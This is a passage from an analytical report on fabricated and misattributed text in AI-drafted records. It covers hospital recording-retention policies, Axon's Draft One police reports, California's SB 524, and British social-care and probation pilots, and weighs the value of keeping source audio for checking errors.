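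It is reasonable to hold the signer responsible for errors a careful reader would notice, such as a row of question marks or the wrong patient's name. It is harder to justify this for a plausible false sentence that even an attentive doctor would probably accept. The supplier has more control than the doctor over how often such sentences appear, and the employer decides how much time the doctor has to check for them.

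## What is lost when the recording is deleted

In October 2024, Martin Raison, Nabla's chief technology officer, told Burke and Schellmann that the company's tool erased the original audio for "data safety reasons". William Saunders, the former OpenAI engineer, objected, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth", meaning the recording. He worried about transcripts that nobody double-checks and clinicians who can't play the audio to confirm what they read.

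*All you need to know about Nabla's privacy and security features* (Baudelaire, 2023) explains that Nabla processes the audio in chunks during the visit and discards each chunk afterwards. Nabla therefore never has a complete recording, and a doctor who doubts a sentence in the draft has nothing to replay, even if the patient has only just left.

Written out in steps, Saunders's objection looks like this:

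1. A false sentence in a note can look just like a true one.
2. The doctor and the patient may not remember whether anyone said it.
3. Only the source recording can then settle the question.
4. The recording no longer exists.
5. So there are errors that nobody can prove or count.

The experiments on doctors' reviews support the claims that fabricated text can look plausible and that memory is unreliable. The claim that only the recording can show whether text was fabricated is too strong. Whether the recording still exists depends on the product.

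### What other evidence can reveal

If the transcript survives, readers can use it to find errors the language model made when writing the note. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a patient group's summary of an article by Goodman and Morgan in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, describes a hypothetical case. A patient says that his back pain is "like fire across the side", hurts to the touch and gets no worse when he moves. The draft note records "musculoskeletal back pain" and a plan for physical therapy. It omits the patient's description, which might point to shingles without a rash, but a reader could still find that description in the transcript.

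A transcript alone does not show which sentences the speech model invented, and it may also be deleted soon after the audio. Nabla deletes transcripts and notes from its application after 14 days by default, and from its backups a week later.

Other records can expose a falsehood without the recording. If a note mentions a blood test that nobody ordered, the laboratory will have no request for it. If a note lists Prozac, the prescribing record shows whether the patient takes it. Patients can also contradict false statements about themselves. IPCSG mentions a British patient who was invited to diabetes screening because an AI tool had generated false diagnoses for him.

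This kind of evidence shows that a statement is false, but not how it got into the record. How it got there hardly matters to the patient, who mainly needs the false diagnosis removed, but an engineer has to know the cause to prevent another false entry.

The recording matters most for statements about what was said in the conversation. Entries such as "advised of the risk of bleeding", "declined referral" and "denies thoughts of self-harm" cannot be checked against laboratory or pharmacy records. If the patient later disputes such an entry, she has only her memory to set against a note that a professional signed at the time, and a complaints officer or court may well believe the note.

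Even a recording can't settle everything. The crucial words may be inaudible, as was the answer about allergies that one scribe turned into an allergy to aspirin. The recording can't show whether a doctor silently examined a rash. And if a doctor states a wrong diagnosis aloud, the recording will accurately reproduce the mistake.

Without the audio, it is usually impossible to prove that a sentence in the transcript was invented if it concerns something that left no trace outside the conversation. Counting errors, however, requires only a sample of recordings.

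### Four uses for a recording

A hospital might want to go back to the audio for four purposes, which require different recordings for different lengths of time:

| Purpose | Recordings needed | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a draft note | Every visit | Until the clinician signs |
| Settling a later dispute | The disputed visit, which nobody can identify in advance | Months or years |
| Auditing a product in one hospital | A selection that includes difficult visits | Until the reviewers finish |
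| Measuring an error rate | A large random sample | Until the reviewers finish |

Only disputes require a hospital to keep every recording for a long time. Auditors look for faults to fix, so they can concentrate on recordings with noisy rooms, interpreters or long silences. Such a sample would exaggerate the overall error rate, so measuring that rate requires random selection.

Measuring how often a product fabricates text also requires a fairly large sample of recordings. Suppose 1% of visits lead to fabricated text. A sample of 100 recordings would have a 37% chance of containing no such visit (0.99^100), and the hospital might wrongly conclude that its product never fabricates text. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. If reviewers found exactly ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. At fifteen minutes a visit, reviewing 1,000 recordings would mean listening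 to 250 hours of audio, which is a lot for a single clinic but manageable for a large health system or a regulator.

### The case for deletion

Stored recordings can leak, and the number at risk grows with the time a company keeps them:

recordings held at one time = visits per year × days kept ÷ 365

Nabla reports 40 million visits a year. A vendor with that volume would hold about 1.5 million recordings if it kept each one for 14 days, 3.3 million at 30 days and 240 million at six years. A leaked recording is also worse than a leaked note in one respect, because people cannot change their voices as they can a password. The Canadian law firm BLG (2026) reports that the country's privacy regulators treat recordings and full transcripts as high-risk, citing voice biometrics (features of a voice that identify the speaker), the accidental capture of other information and greater exposure in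 a breach.

Recordings also contain things that a doctor would leave out of the note. A patient may mention an affair or a brother's drinking while explaining why she sleeps badly, and the note may need only the insomnia. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) describes privacy concerns among both patients and practitioners as mental health providers adopt the technology. Relatives, children and people behind a curtain may also be recorded without their consent. Removing a bystander's details from the audio takes much more work than removing them from the note, which a clinician can do in seconds.

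A company that holds recordings may want to use them for its own products. Microsoft lets selected employees open recordings or transcripts from Dragon Copilot, the successor to DAX Copilot, to resolve support requests or to check clinical accuracy while improving its models. Microsoft says in its *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* that it trains models only on anonymised data. According to BLG, Canadian rules do not allow companies to train models on personal health information, even with consent.

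A vendor may still be able to use recordings to develop new products after the hospital deletes its own copies. IPCSG reports that AI companies keep de-identified transcripts and recordings while hospitals destroy theirs. The hospital then has no recordings to check the current product against.

Fear of lawsuits seems to be a major reason for deletion in the United States. According to IPCSG's summary of the journal article, hospitals keep transcripts long enough for doctors to edit their notes but destroy them before lawyers would typically file a malpractice claim. Most or perhaps all American institutions reportedly do this. The estimate comes from conversations with colleagues and discussions in professional networks, because hospitals do not publish their transcript policies.

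Fear of lawsuits is a much weaker reason to delete recordings than the risk of a data breach. Hospitals legitimately worry that a lawyer could quote a stray remark from a long transcript out of context, but the recording could also clear a doctor whom a patient had wrongly accused. A policy designed to remove evidence before a claim arrives also protects the institution at the patient's expense.

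The effect of keeping recordings on what patients say may be more important. A patient who fears that a recording will be kept for years may not mention drug use or violence at home, and her medical record will then be incomplete even if the transcript is accurate.

In the Australian commentary *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?*, Cullen (2026) warns that patients may lose trust in the medical system if their data is not safeguarded. Cullen does not measure how much storage time affects what patients disclose.

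### The duty to keep little and the duty to be accurate

Article 5 of the UK GDPR, Britain's main data protection law, limits personal data to what an organisation needs for its purpose and forbids keeping it in identifiable form for longer than that purpose requires. It also requires the data to be accurate and the organisation to be able to show that it complies.

How long a hospital may keep a recording depends on what the recording is for. If it is only used to produce a note, that purpose ends when the clinician signs the note, but there is a case for keeping it longer if the hospital also uses it to check the AI scribe.

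NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, guidance from March 2026, allows an organisation to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary as accurate, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. The exception matters because English hospitals have to audit the accuracy of their AI scribes.

Patients have rights over a recording while it exists. Article 15 of the UK GDPR lets them get a copy, Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected, and Article 18 lets them restrict its use while the organisation checks a disputed fact. NHS England tells organisations to pause deletion when a patient asks for a copy, and not to delete restricted data.

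These rights are of little help if the recording is deleted at sign-off, which will usually come before the patient reads the note. In NHS England's suggested wording, clinicians promise patients that the recording will be deleted after the accuracy check. NHS England considers the right to correction satisfied once the organisation has corrected the output and deleted the audio and transcript. That works when the patient and clinician agree that there was a mistake, but if the clinician insists that the note is right, the patient has lost her best evidence.

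American patients face a similar problem. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets them ask a provider to amend their records, but the provider may refuse if it considers the records accurate and complete (45 CFR 164.526).

Canadian bodies mostly favour deleting recordings early but disagree about when. OIPC BC's *AI scribes and BC privacy law*, from British Columbia's privacy commissioner, tells organisations to delete voice recordings after transcription and to have a person review all AI-generated content. An organisation following this literally could delete the audio before the review began. Quebec's medical regulator suggests destroying recordings and verbatim transcripts after the doctor finalises the chart entry, according to CMPA, an association that provides legal support to Canadian doctors. Most of the country's medical regulators do not generally address the question.

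Elsewhere, CMPA advises that a recording made while providing care is likely to be part of the clinical record. The two positions may be compatible if a scribe's audio is only a drafting aid, while a video of a patient's walk, for example, is itself clinical information. But a doctor who relied on only one of these pages could reach the wrong conclusion about what to keep.

### What vendors and hospitals keep in 2026

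Published retention periods range from nothing to six years or more. Heidi Health transcribes live consultations as they happen and never stores the audio. West Herts Hospitals' *Ambient voice technology*, a leaflet from an English hospital trust that uses Heidi, tells patients the same. Transcripts and notes last longer, from 1 to 90 days as each organisation chooses, according to Heidi Health's *What is Data Storage in Healthcare?*

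Several American providers that use Abridge delete recordings after a month, including UCHealth (*Automated appointment notes from your provider*), UC Davis Health (*Clinical Note-Taking Technology*) and CPCMG (*Ambient Documentation (Abridge)*). UCSF Health sets a similar limit for its AI scribe. EverHealth ties deletion to the note rather than to a fixed period.

Two other vendors keep much more. Under Commure's *Data retention policy*, a clinician who deletes a session removes it only from her own account, and the company keeps an encrypted copy for legal and audit purposes. Athelas' *Scribe retention policy* leaves deletion off until a practice enters a number of days.

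| Product or provider | How long the audio lasts |
|---|---|
| Nabla | Not stored by default |
| Heidi Health | Not stored for live consultations |
| EverHealth | Until the clinician finalises the note |
| UCHealth, UC Davis Health and CPCMG | 30 days |
| UCSF Health | Up to 30 days |
| Microsoft (Dragon Copilot) | Up to 90 days |
| Commure | 6 years |
| Athelas | No limit unless the practice sets one |

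Keeping a recording for longer does not always help the person who signs the note. UCHealth's clinicians can consult the recording while they write. Microsoft may keep Dragon Copilot audio for up to 90 days, but nurses who use the product cannot play their recordings back, and they can read the transcript only during their current shift. If they want to check a suspicious sentence against the audio, they are in much the same position as doctors who use Nabla.

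Microsoft's page for nurses also contradicts itself. In one answer, Microsoft explains the lack of playback by saying that it does not retain audio files after processing, but in two others it gives the 90-day limit. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot* also gives 90 days for audio and transcripts, and 180 days for dictation, so the 90-day limit for audio is probably correct. Cullen complains that scribe companies typically fail to disclose how they handle data. Several do publish retention periods, but a patient could still struggle to learn who can listen to the recordings.

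### The lawsuit against Sharp HealthCare

A lawsuit in California shows how a dispute can depend on what people said, or did not say, during a visit. In *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, de Marco (2025) reports that Jose Saucedo, a patient in San Diego, alleges that a Sharp clinic used Abridge to record his July 2025 appointment without telling him. He says he found out by reading his medical notes.

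The complaint alleges that Abridge automatically inserted statements into patients' charts that they "were advised" of the recording and had "consented", even when this had not happened. Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients, according to the lawsuit's estimate. The lawsuit seeks class-action status, damages, corrections to medical records and an order against using the tool without proper consent. Sharp told de Marco that it could not comment on pending litigation.

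If the allegation about consent is true, the notes contained a false statement about the conversation, but not necessarily a hallucination, because software can insert a standard sentence into every note without a model generating it. Either way, a signed record would state that the patient had agreed to something he had never heard about.

The recording would be useful evidence but might not be conclusive. A clinician could ask for consent before she starts recording, and the audio would then not contain the question. The file had also probably been deleted by the time Saucedo sued, unless someone preserved it. He says Sharp told him it could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*, he filed the lawsuit in late November, about four months after the appointment.

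Three patients made similar claims about consent against two other Californian providers, Sutter Health and MemorialCare, in *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), filed in federal court in April. The patients in both lawsuits object to being recorded and to having the recording sent to an outside company, so deleting it sooner would not resolve their complaints. Hospitals can reduce the risk of such lawsuits by asking for consent and noting the answer accurately.

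### Ways to keep some of the audio

Keeping the audio until sign-off, as EverHealth does, adds little to the risk of a breach. It also helps a clinician correct a draft if the product lets her play the relevant passage. But the audio is deleted once she signs, so any errors she overlooked can no longer be proved.

Keeping the recording for a fixed period of about 30 days gives the patient a chance to read the note and object. CPCMG says that its 30 days also leave time for quality assurance. When the period starts matters as much as its length. Under Nabla's *Storage Policy*, the 14-day countdown for stored encounters starts when the clinician creates the encounter, and a reminder is emailed three days before deletion. A doctor who signed months late, as one did in the dictation study, would find that the draft had been deleted. For disputes, it would make more sense to start the countdown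 when the patient can first read the note, and to stop it if she objects.

A hospital could delete its recording if it gave the patient a copy. IPCSG advises patients to record their visits, with permission, and reports that eleven American states require everyone's consent to a recording. It also relays an argument relevant to hospital lawyers, that as more patients record their visits, a hospital that has deleted its own recordings will have nothing to compare with theirs.

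When a patient keeps her own copy of a recording, the risk of a leak moves to her phone, and if she lives with a violent partner, she may not be safe having a record of what she told her doctor. She also needs a recording tool that stays available. Abridge closed its recording app for patients in August 2025, though IPCSG was still recommending it that December. Hospitals could provide the copy instead. NHS England already expects organisations that keep recordings to be able to give patients a copy in a shareable format on request.

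None of these arrangements measures how often a product invents text. To measure that, a hospital needs a random sample of recordings. It could ask a few thousand randomly chosen patients for permission to keep their recordings, have reviewers outside the vendor compare the audio with the transcripts and notes, and then delete the audio. Patients who refuse may have had more sensitive conversations, so the sample would not be perfectly representative, but the hospital could report how many refused and in which clinics.

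Products that never store audio make this harder. Heidi lets users upload recordings, so a hospital could record the sampled visits on its own device and upload them afterwards, although the software may not process an uploaded file exactly as it does live speech. Nabla's optional feedback is a poor substitute. According to Nabla's *Feedback*, the feedback can include the last two minutes of audio, with beeps over identifying details. Fabricated text from earlier in the visit would fall outside the clip, and a doctor who hadn't noticed it would have no reason to report it.

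The journal article that IPCSG summarises also suggests ways to ease hospitals' fear of lawsuits. Hospitals could permanently remove identifying details from transcripts, or keep some transcripts strictly for quality improvement, which may shield them from disclosure in court. New laws could protect the rest. These proposals would help researchers find errors in notes, but researchers also need the recordings to measure fabricated text, and a voice is much harder to anonymise than text.

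## Fabricated text in police, court and social-care records

A patient and her doctor normally both want the medical note to be right. But a police report can help convict the person on the recording, and a social worker's record can influence whether a parent keeps her child. If such a record contains a false sentence, the official who signed it may end up defending it against the person it describes.

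A defence lawyer has a stronger reason than a busy doctor to compare the text with the audio. Police forces also usually keep body-camera footage as evidence, whereas many AI scribes delete their recordings. But the evidence about errors is weaker than in medicine, because it consists mostly of interviews, public records and single cases, which cannot show how often the software invents text.

### How Draft One turns audio into a police report

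Axon, an American company that makes Tasers and body cameras, announced its report-writing software, Draft One, in April 2024. According to 404 Media's *Here Is What Axon’s Bodycam Report Writing AI Looks Like*, Draft One used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, to write reports from body-camera audio. That does not establish which speech recognition model produced the transcript. It could be Whisper or another model, so Whisper's fabrication rates are weak evidence of how often police reports contain fabricated text.

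A Texas sheriff's office told 404 Media that once an incident is over, Draft One transcribes the audio and, within about five minutes, drafts a narrative from the transcript. The officer then edits the draft, adds missing details and signs it digitally. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that investigated Draft One in 2025, found that the software uses only the spoken words, not the video.

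False statements can therefore enter at the same two stages as in a medical note. EFF gives an example of an error at the second stage. A suspect may say "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that he is listening, and the draft could present this as agreement or even a confession, although every word of the transcript is correct.

Drafts also contain bracketed prompts for details the audio may not supply, such as what a suspect looked like. Officers have to fill in or delete each prompt before they can continue, according to The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025). The Texas sheriff's office believes the prompts keep the software from guessing. They probably help in the same way as the "unknown" option in the GPT-4 experiments on clinical notes. They would not help with a sentence the speech model had invented, because the information would then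 seem to be in the transcript.

### A fact that the officer did not remember

An Oklahoma City officer named Gilbert told reporters that Draft One had written a better report than he could have, "and it was 100% accurate". Fortune (2024) reported that the draft even included another officer's mention of the colour of the suspects' car, which Gilbert did not remember hearing.

The US Justice Department's COPS Office, which supports local policing, passes on the view that this feature is a benefit because the software captures speech that an officer did not notice or has forgotten. It often will be, for example when a microphone picks up a useful remark while an officer is chasing someone. But Gilbert could not have known from memory whether his colleague had mentioned the colour or the software had invented it. He could have found out only by replaying the audio or asking the colleague.

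By signing Draft One's default statement, officers confirm that their report is "an accurate representation of my recollection" and that they are willing to testify to its accuracy. An officer who signs a report containing a fact he does not recall is confirming something untrue about his memory, even if the fact is right.

David Ferguson, who heads the Utah Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told The Park Record that a draft could also change what an officer remembers. The officer might then repeat the software's account in court and sincerely believe it. Doctors face a similar risk when they read a scribe's note, but they rarely have to testify to a jury about what they remember of the visit.

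### Planted errors and the time they take

Axon's Draft One has one of the few tools for testing whether people read the draft. A police agency can turn on a setting that puts obvious errors into every draft, which the officer has to remove before continuing. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, used this setting during a 90-day trial with six deputies, who did not use Draft One for major incidents or possible felonies. Sergeant Skyler Talbot told The Park Record that the planted errors made deputies read the reports, but that the time savings were then less impressive. The office considered the setting essential and decided not to buy the product.

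One small trial suggests that part of the time saved elsewhere comes from officers reading less carefully, though it cannot show how much time careful reading takes in general. Most agencies leave the setting off, according to a remark by Axon's chief executive reported in Techdirt's *Report Says AI That Hallucinated A Cop Into A Frog Is Making*. Police in nearby Heber City had it turned off during their own trial, and their chief, Parker Sever, did not know it existed.

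The setting is also a limited test, because an officer who deletes a silly sentence has looked at the page but may still accept a false car colour. EFF also found that Axon had told police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had, on at least three occasions, let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread reports.

Sever expects supervisors and records staff to catch faulty reports. They can catch missing sections and contradictions, but because they were not at the scene, they are less likely than the officer to notice a plausible fabricated detail unless they watch the footage.

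### The officer who became a frog

The best-known error in an AI police report comes from Heber City, Utah, where software generated a report in which an officer turned into a frog. FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* reported the error in December 2025. Sergeant Rick Keel explained that the body camera had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) repeated the story to a national audience.

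An earlier account conflicts with this one. The Park Record reports that Sever told the city council about the frog in late October, before Heber City's trial began. He said the report came from the police in West Jordan, where his son-in-law works, and that *Harry Potter* had been on. In his version, a magic book also appeared and granted wishes.

| | The Park Record | FOX 13 News |
|---|---|---|
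| Who told the story | Sever, Heber City's police chief | Keel, a Heber City sergeant |
| When | Late October 2025 | December 2025 |
| Whose report it was | West Jordan police | Heber City police |
| What was playing | *Harry Potter* | *The Princess and the Frog* |

The two departments could each have had a report with a frog in it, but it seems more likely that one story changed as people retold it. It is also unclear which product wrote the line. Heber City was testing both Draft One and Code Four, a cheaper start-up product that uses video as well as audio. Techdirt blames Draft One, but FOX 13 does not say which it was.

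Both accounts agree on the cause. If they are right, the microphone picked up real speech from a film, and the software presented it as part of the incident. The text was misattributed, not fabricated, which is closer to recording a doctor's family history as the patient's. Removing silence and noise would not have prevented the error.

Background speech is more dangerous when it fits the scene than when it produces an obvious error, such as a policeman turning into a frog. If a crime drama is playing and a character says that he has a gun, the line could be mistaken for a suspect's threat. Checking the footage would reveal the error in seconds, but an officer who had not noticed the television might see no reason to check.

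Heber City kept using AI to write reports. In KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026), Sever said in May that AI had cut the time to write a report from an hour to about ten minutes, and that the AI versions he had read were better than what officers wrote before. KPCW disclosed that the city helps fund it. The city's police cameras can also translate live during traffic stops. If a translation is wrong, a driver may answer a question the officer never asked, and only someone who knows both languages could find the mistake on the recording. Sever still wants professional translators for interviews and investigations.

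### Why Axon did not keep the drafts

In 2025, the original draft from Axon's Draft One disappeared once an officer copied the text into the police records system and closed the window. EFF found a public discussion in which an Axon product manager said the company did not store the draft "by design" because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Axon did keep the edited version if the officer submitted it to the company's own records system.

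Axon defended the design in a statement to Ars Technica for *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*. The company argued that officers remain fully responsible for what they submit and that Draft One follows the long-standing police practice of saving only the final report. Another Axon manager compared Draft One to a word processor, on the grounds that nobody expects officers to save every version as they type.

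EFF answers, more convincingly, that a word-processed report has one author, whereas a Draft One report has two. If a report contains a false confession, a court may need to know whether the software wrote it or the officer added it, because lying in a report is a serious offence and overlooking a software error is not. Without the draft, an officer who lied can blame the software, and an honest officer has no way to prove that the software made the mistake.

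However, an investigator needs the recording, not just the draft, to check whether anyone said the disputed words. To find out which of the software's two stages went wrong, the investigator would also need the transcript, or would have to run the speech recognition again, which might not produce the same result.

The missing drafts also make it hard to measure errors across a department. Draft One's logs record when an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the officer changed. In 2025, police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not even list the reports that officers had written with it. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, could list its reports because it put a disclosure in each one. A search for that wording found more than 3,000 reports from December 2024 to March 2025. Axon tracked internally which reports used Draft One, and it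 exported the data for the Frederick police when they struggled to answer a records request.

EFF campaigns against AI-written police reports, so its choice of examples is not neutral. But the main facts come from Axon's manuals, statements by an Axon manager, and emails that police departments released.

### California's law on AI-written reports

California's governor signed Senate Bill 524 on 10 October 2025, according to Gov1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, as Vince (2025), in *New Calif. Law Outlines New AI Police Reporting Guidelines*, explains. It has four main parts:

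- The report must name each AI program and state that AI wrote it fully or in part.
- The officer must sign to confirm that he has reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct.
- The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report.
- An audit trail must identify who used the AI and any footage behind the report.

According to news reports, the disclosure must appear on every page. According to a California Legislature analysis of the bill, agencies could instead put it in the body of the text.

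Signing that a report is "true and correct" holds an officer to a higher standard than Axon's default statement does, because the phrase does not refer to the officer's recollection. An officer in Gilbert's position would therefore need some basis other than memory for the colour of the car. The law does not require him to replay the footage, but that is the most obvious way to be sure.

Keeping the first draft directly addresses the question of who wrote the report. EFF, which supported the bill, expects judges and defence lawyers to be able to compare the two versions and see what the officer changed. The first draft may be less useful if the officer generated several and worked from a later one. The draft also does not count as the officer's own statement, according to ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. That seems fair, since the officer did not write it, but it may restrict how lawyers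 can use the draft to challenge the officer's testimony.

In July 2025, EFF argued that Draft One, as it then worked, could not comply with the bill. A Californian agency can now lawfully use such software only if the product or the agency saves the first draft. The law does not apply to Heber City or any other department outside the state.

### How a defendant can challenge the report

Supporters of the California bill told the Legislature that prosecutors usually rely almost entirely on police reports when they file charges and do no investigation of their own. The bill's sponsor was an association of public defenders, who have an interest in emphasising this. If the claim is even roughly true, a false statement in a report can affect someone's liberty before any lawyer has watched the footage. A defendant may also plead guilty before then.

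Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, have refused to accept any police narrative written with AI help. In a memo quoted by EFF, they said they may accept such reports once the products improve. The refusal protects defendants from errors that AI introduces, although officers' own reports can be wrong too.

Elsewhere, the main safeguard is the defence lawyer. Ferguson argued that it would be unethical for a defence lawyer to take an AI-drafted report at face value, so lawyers will have to check even basic details against the footage in more and more cases. Public defenders often have too many clients already. The time officers save could therefore become extra work for the defence, and the footage does not help a defendant whose lawyer has no time to watch it.

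### What social workers in Britain reported

British social workers use similar software to record home visits, assessments and meetings. The fullest account of their experience is *Scribe and prejudice?*, a study published in February 2026 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body. The study's interviews took place between spring and autumn 2025 across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that comments on adult social care law.

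Oliver Bruff, one of the institute's researchers, described the method in CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care*, the record of a webinar. The team held 39 interviews, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest with senior managers and specialists from industry and universities. Accounts that mention 39 social workers therefore slightly overstate the number. The researchers sorted the answers by theme.

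The social workers were enthusiastic. Some told the team that they spent half as long on documents, while others saved only two or three minutes now and then. Several could finish work on time for the first time in years, and many felt more present with families because they were not taking notes.

They had also caught serious errors. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026), an article by the institute's associate director, mentions "gibberish" around names and false reports of suicidal thoughts. A false report like that could change how professionals treat a child or judge a parent. A colleague who later read it in the file might be right to act at once, because waiting to confirm a real risk of suicide could be dangerous.

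It is unclear how the false reports arose. The speech model may have invented the words, or the tool may have assigned one person's remark to another. A language model could also have inferred suicidal thoughts from a remark about feeling hopeless. The transcript would contain fabricated text only if the speech model invented the words.

The study also did not compare records with recordings, so it cannot give an error rate and includes only errors that somebody noticed. Its participants already used the tools, so the sample may have favoured people who liked them. CARE (2026), a British charity, wrote that false warnings of suicidal ideation had appeared in official records, but Parker describes errors that social workers caught in documents, perhaps before they reached the official file.

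Some social workers spent a few minutes checking a document and others spent hours, yet all carried full responsibility for the result. Parker wants employers to protect the time the tools save so that staff can use some of it for review. She also concedes that a transcription tool, used responsibly, may produce records as good as or better than those of an overstretched social worker. Nobody can yet compare the products on accuracy, because independent evaluations are lacking.

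Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services at Dumfries and Galloway council in southern Scotland, told the same webinar that the council had trained 1,100 staff to use a tool called Magic Notes and had about 300 regular users. Staff must edit every note before copying it into the council's records system. Managers then check that records are personal to the child and do not look as though AI wrote them.

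The second check can make a record more personal, which is good for a child who may read it as an adult. But if a manager only improves the style, a false sentence may become harder to recognise as a machine's mistake. To protect the child, the manager would also have to compare some records with the audio.

People can ask for their social-care files, and for corrections to them, under the same British data protection law that covers medical records, with some exceptions. But they may ask decades later. Morgan described the file as the record of somebody's life, and adults who grew up in care come back to read theirs. By then the social worker may have retired, and if the council has deleted the audio, a disputed remark from childhood will be almost impossible to disprove.

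### Probation, courts and public meetings

The Ministry of Justice's *Speech AI* describes a pilot, in probation services in Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales, of tools that transcribe and summarise conversations with people on probation into structured notes. An officer can use what someone says in these meetings as a reason to return them to prison. If the notes included an invented admission of drinking, for example, the person could be sent back to prison, and their lawyer would need the audio to show that they never made it.

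Records like these can also become evidence in court. Parker warns of legal consequences if faulty material from a transcription tool is used in formal proceedings, and social work still has no clear guidance on appropriate use of these tools. A judge who reads a social worker's signed statement may not know that software drafted the notes behind it.

Court transcripts have more protection. In American federal courts, the law presumes that a certified transcript is correct, but the clerk must keep the original notes or recordings for at least ten years (28 U.S.C. § 753). If the parties to an appeal disagree about what happened at trial, the trial court decides. Several people on opposing sides also heard the words and can object to the transcript, whereas few medical or social-care records can be checked by so many people.

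Courts would still need these protections if they used AI. In the laboratory test described earlier, Whisper large-v3 hallucinated more often on US Supreme Court speech than on mock medical consultations, though this does not show how any court's own system performs.

The minutes of a public meeting are easier for outsiders to check when the council publishes a recording and keeps it online. The University of Michigan researcher who told AP about text that Whisper had fabricated was studying public meetings. British councils can now use Minute, a government tool that *Transcribing trust* (Parker, 2025) lists among several new transcription tools for public services.

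### What it takes to replay the audio

Keeping the audio makes it possible to prove an error, but somebody has to suspect one and then listen. The settings differ in how likely that is:

| Record | Who checks it first | Who else has a reason to listen |
|---|---|---|
| Medical note | The clinician | The patient, if the recording still exists when she reads the note |
| Police report | The officer, often followed by a supervisor | The defence lawyer |
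| Social-care record | The social worker, sometimes followed by a manager | The family, or the child years later |
| Court transcript | The person who certifies it | Lawyers on both sides |

Lack of time is the main obstacle to reviewing evidence. Guillaume Delepine, who runs Longeye, a company that sells software for searching digital evidence, told Axios that about 70% of investigators say they cannot review all the digital evidence they collect. He has a commercial interest in that figure, but the problem he describes is plausible.

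Listening to the footage would use up much of the time that the software saves an officer. Suppose an incident produced 30 minutes of footage and the report took ten minutes instead of an hour, as in Sever's example. Replaying all the footage would cut the saving from 50 minutes to 20. The officer could save more time by replaying only the most important passages, such as admissions, threats and descriptions of suspects. Timestamps, like those in the Code Four report that FOX 13 saw, make those passages easier to find.

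A department could also check a random sample to measure how often its reports contain false statements. If the 3,000 reports from Palm Beach County each came from 20 minutes of footage, replaying all the footage would take 1,000 hours, while replaying the footage for a sample of 300 reports would take 100. If 1% of reports contained invented text, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). Police departments that keep their footage could do this now, without the new recordings and consents many hospitals would need.
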